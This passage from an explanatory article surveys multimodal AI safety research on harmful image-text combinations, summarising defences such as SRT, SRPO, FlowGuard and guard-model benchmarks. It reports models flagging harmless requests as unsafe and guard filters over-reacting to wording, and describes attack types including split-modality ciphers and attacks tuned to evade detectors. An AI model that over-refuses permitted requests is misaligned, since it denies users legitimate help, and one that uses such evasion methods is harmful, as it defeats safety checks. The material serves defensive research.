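Luong and colleagues then gave three models the correct conditions in words. The table compares the models' accuracy before and after this change. The figures for safe scenarios are calculated from the category results and the reported drops.

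| Model | Unsafe scenarios | Safe scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71%, 100% | 58%, 41% | 64%, 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43%, 99% | 68%, 31% | 55%, 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 56%, 98% | 73%, 27% | 64%, 62% |

Accuracy rose only on the unsafe scenarios, and the models called most of the safe ones unsafe, so perception was not the only problem. In one safe scenario, they treated a phone notification as proof that a driver was using the phone. Better perception would therefore help less than the large gains on unsafe scenarios suggest, and a developer who tested only unsafe scenarios would miss these errors.

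### Risks not seen and risks not connected

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* defines cross-modal safety drift as the loss of safety in vision-language models when a picture makes harmless wording dangerous. Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the picture supplied it.

The researchers read 200 of the model's unsafe answers. Half came from requests with safe text and an unsafe image, and half from requests in which both were safe. In 37% of the answers, the model seemed not to detect the risk. For instance, it gave ordinary communication tips to someone in a "high-pressure situation", although the picture showed a woman holding a gun. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content but didn't connect it to safety. For example, it identified a firearm in one picture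 and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

The 37% may be too high, because a model can detect a gun without mentioning it. The study also measured attention in the layers that control refusal. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while the risky parts of images received 3.0% of the attention to images. These shares are hard to compare, since an image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so each token gets a smaller share.

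The proposed repair, SRT, starts from this vector:

v = mean activation on harmful typed requests the model refuses − mean activation on risky combinations it answers

SRT adds v shortly before the layers that produce refusals. Training then adjusts v so that it keeps its effect on risky combinations but changes harmless requests as little as possible. The table compares the rates of unsafe answers without a defence and with SRT on two tests in which the text and the image are each safe on their own.

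| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe, safe text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7%, 19.8% | 56.7%, 19.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9%, 23.4% | 82.2%, 21.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7%, 41.3% | 79.5%, 13.4% |

These gains aren't only due to more refusals. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. The model's score on MME barely changed. Its score on MM-Vet didn't change either, but that result is less informative because the researchers used all of MM-Vet's questions as harmless training examples.

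ShiftDC, which assesses safety from a caption, raised Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate on the HoliSafe pairs from 56.7% to 86.5%. Captions may leave out the ordinary detail that makes a pair dangerous, so a correction that works for openly harmful images can make harm from combined inputs worse.

### Training the reasoning

Cai and colleagues try to prevent the same failures through training. They started with about 25,000 safe images and used AI agents, followed by human review, to produce 4,779 examples. Each example has a safe image, a safe text and a chain of reasoning that explains why combining them is dangerous.

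Their method, SRPO, compares ways of continuing a chain of reasoning. At each step, the model generates continuations until one reaches the correct safe answer and another doesn't. The training loss for that step is:

loss = −k · log σ(log P(good continuation) − log P(bad continuation))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and k sets the strength. The loss falls as the good continuation becomes more likely than the bad one, so the model learns where its reasoning went wrong as well as which final answer was better.

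SRPO lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 75.3% to 42.4% on USB, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues chose largely for its pairs of safe images and safe text. On VLSBench, which pairs unsafe images with safe text, the safety score rose from 20.5% to 67.4%. Even so, about two in five attacks on USB still worked after the training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower attack success rate without it, at 32.8%.

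Some requests remain ambiguous even with perfect reasoning. For example, a person with two cleaning products may plan to use them on different days. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes training models to ask a clarifying question in such cases. For the cleaning products, a warning not to mix them would be better than a question, because it is useful whatever the user intends.

### Comparing three predictions

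FlowGuard looks for combinations that make a model behave unusually. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, run the model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and on both together. Each run gives a probability distribution over the first word of the answer: P_text, P_image and P_both. FlowGuard calculates four numbers from them:

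influence of the image = KL(P_both ‖ P_text)

influence of the text = KL(P_both ‖ P_image)

agreement = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image)

synergy = [H(P_text) + H(P_image)] ÷ 2 − H(P_both)

KL is the divergence used earlier for speech and text. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version that runs from 0 to 1. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. If the text alone and the image alone each leave four equally likely first words, both entropies are 2 bits. If the combination leaves two equally likely words, its entropy is 1 bit and the synergy is +1. If it leaves eight, its entropy is 3 bits and the synergy is −1.

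An anomaly detector learns the usual pattern of these numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about images, without needing examples of attacks, and blocks requests that don't fit the pattern. The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on requests from MM-SafetyBench. Llama Guard 4 is a filter that judges the text and image together.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
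| Many examples of harmful answers, in text | 58.4% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Typographic image | 84.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Image and text optimised together | 96.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| Cipher that needs both image and text | 94.8% | 20.2% | 9.1% |

FlowGuard did better than Llama Guard 4 against the attacks that combine inputs, but worse against the other two. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and took 1.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4. FlowGuard can also work through a commercial interface that reveals the probabilities of the most likely next words. When it had only this access to GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average.

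But an unusual prediction is not the same as a harmful request. The bathroom photo and its question fit together naturally, so FlowGuard might detect nothing unusual about them. It did cut the success rate of VLSU's plain unsafe requests from 36.8% to 3.1%, but these may include many pairs with an openly unsafe image or text. A harder test would use only pairs whose parts are safe on their own, and compare harmful combinations with harmless ones.

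Attackers who know about the detector can also weaken it. When Yeon and colleagues optimised attacks to look normal, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.78. At that setting, 42.1% of the attacks still worked on the undefended model, so some would probably get past the detector and succeed.

### Filters that read everything at once

Giving a filter all the inputs doesn't ensure that it uses them together. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general omni-models and eight dedicated guard models as filters on about 184,000 requests from 37 sources. On average, the models caught 86% of unsafe requests in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio. They caught only 39% of those in SIUO, where the text and image are safe separately but unsafe together.

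The table gives the share of requests that six of the filters flagged. The last column is for harmless pictures paired with phrases common in jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown.

| Filter | Unsafe pairs of safe parts (SIUO) | Ordinary image questions | Harmless pictures with jailbreak-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
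| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, trained as a guard | 49% | 0% | 47% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught the most unsafe pairs, but it flagged the harmless pictures paired with suspicious wording just as often. OmniGuard-7B rarely flagged harmless pairs but missed almost all the unsafe ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 separated harmful from harmless combinations better than the dedicated guards in the table, though neither did it well.

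Guard training also made Qwen3-Omni more likely to react to wording alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank ones, the trained version still flagged 49% of the requests, compared with 19% before training. Developers of guard models should therefore include harmless pairs with alarming wording in the training data.

### What deployed filters check

Deployed filters don't always cover every type of input. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the company's moderation model for developers accepts text and images but doesn't classify audio. A voice application that relies on this model has to send it a transcript, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, so the model can't check background sounds or the speaker's voice.

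OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that takes text and images and returns one overall verdict, a score for each category of harm and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered the category. The single verdict doesn't show that the model considers what the text and image mean together, because it could also come from scoring each separately and taking the higher score.

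A developer can test whether a filter detects harmful combinations by submitting the text alone, the image alone and then both together. If the score for dangerous pairs is never much higher than the larger of the two separate scores, the filter is in effect scoring each input separately. The developer then needs another check on the whole request, such as a general omni-model told to look for dangerous combinations.

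### How much of the defence should cover the joint input?

Every request with more than one input should go through at least one check that examines the inputs together. Filters that examine each input separately are still worth keeping because they catch most openly harmful requests.

The share of new work that the joint input deserves depends on how many attacks use it. The average filter in Omni-UBench missed about 12% of unsafe requests in a single modality and 61% of the unsafe pairs in SIUO. If q is the share of attacks that combine safe parts, these account for at least half of all misses when:

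q × 0.61 ≥ (1 − q) × 0.12

This is true once q reaches about 16%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which misses fewer requests of both kinds, the threshold is about 19%. If roughly one attack in six combines safe parts, a developer could start by giving half of any new detection work to the joint input. An application that accepts only one input at a time needs no joint detection work, and one that mostly receives plain typed requests needs less than half.

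That work should include matched examples. For each dangerous pair, the developer can add a harmless pair with the same picture and another with the same text, so that a model can't learn the right answer from either input alone. Text-only controls, like those *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides for its image-text tests, can then help show whether the model is still judging by the text.
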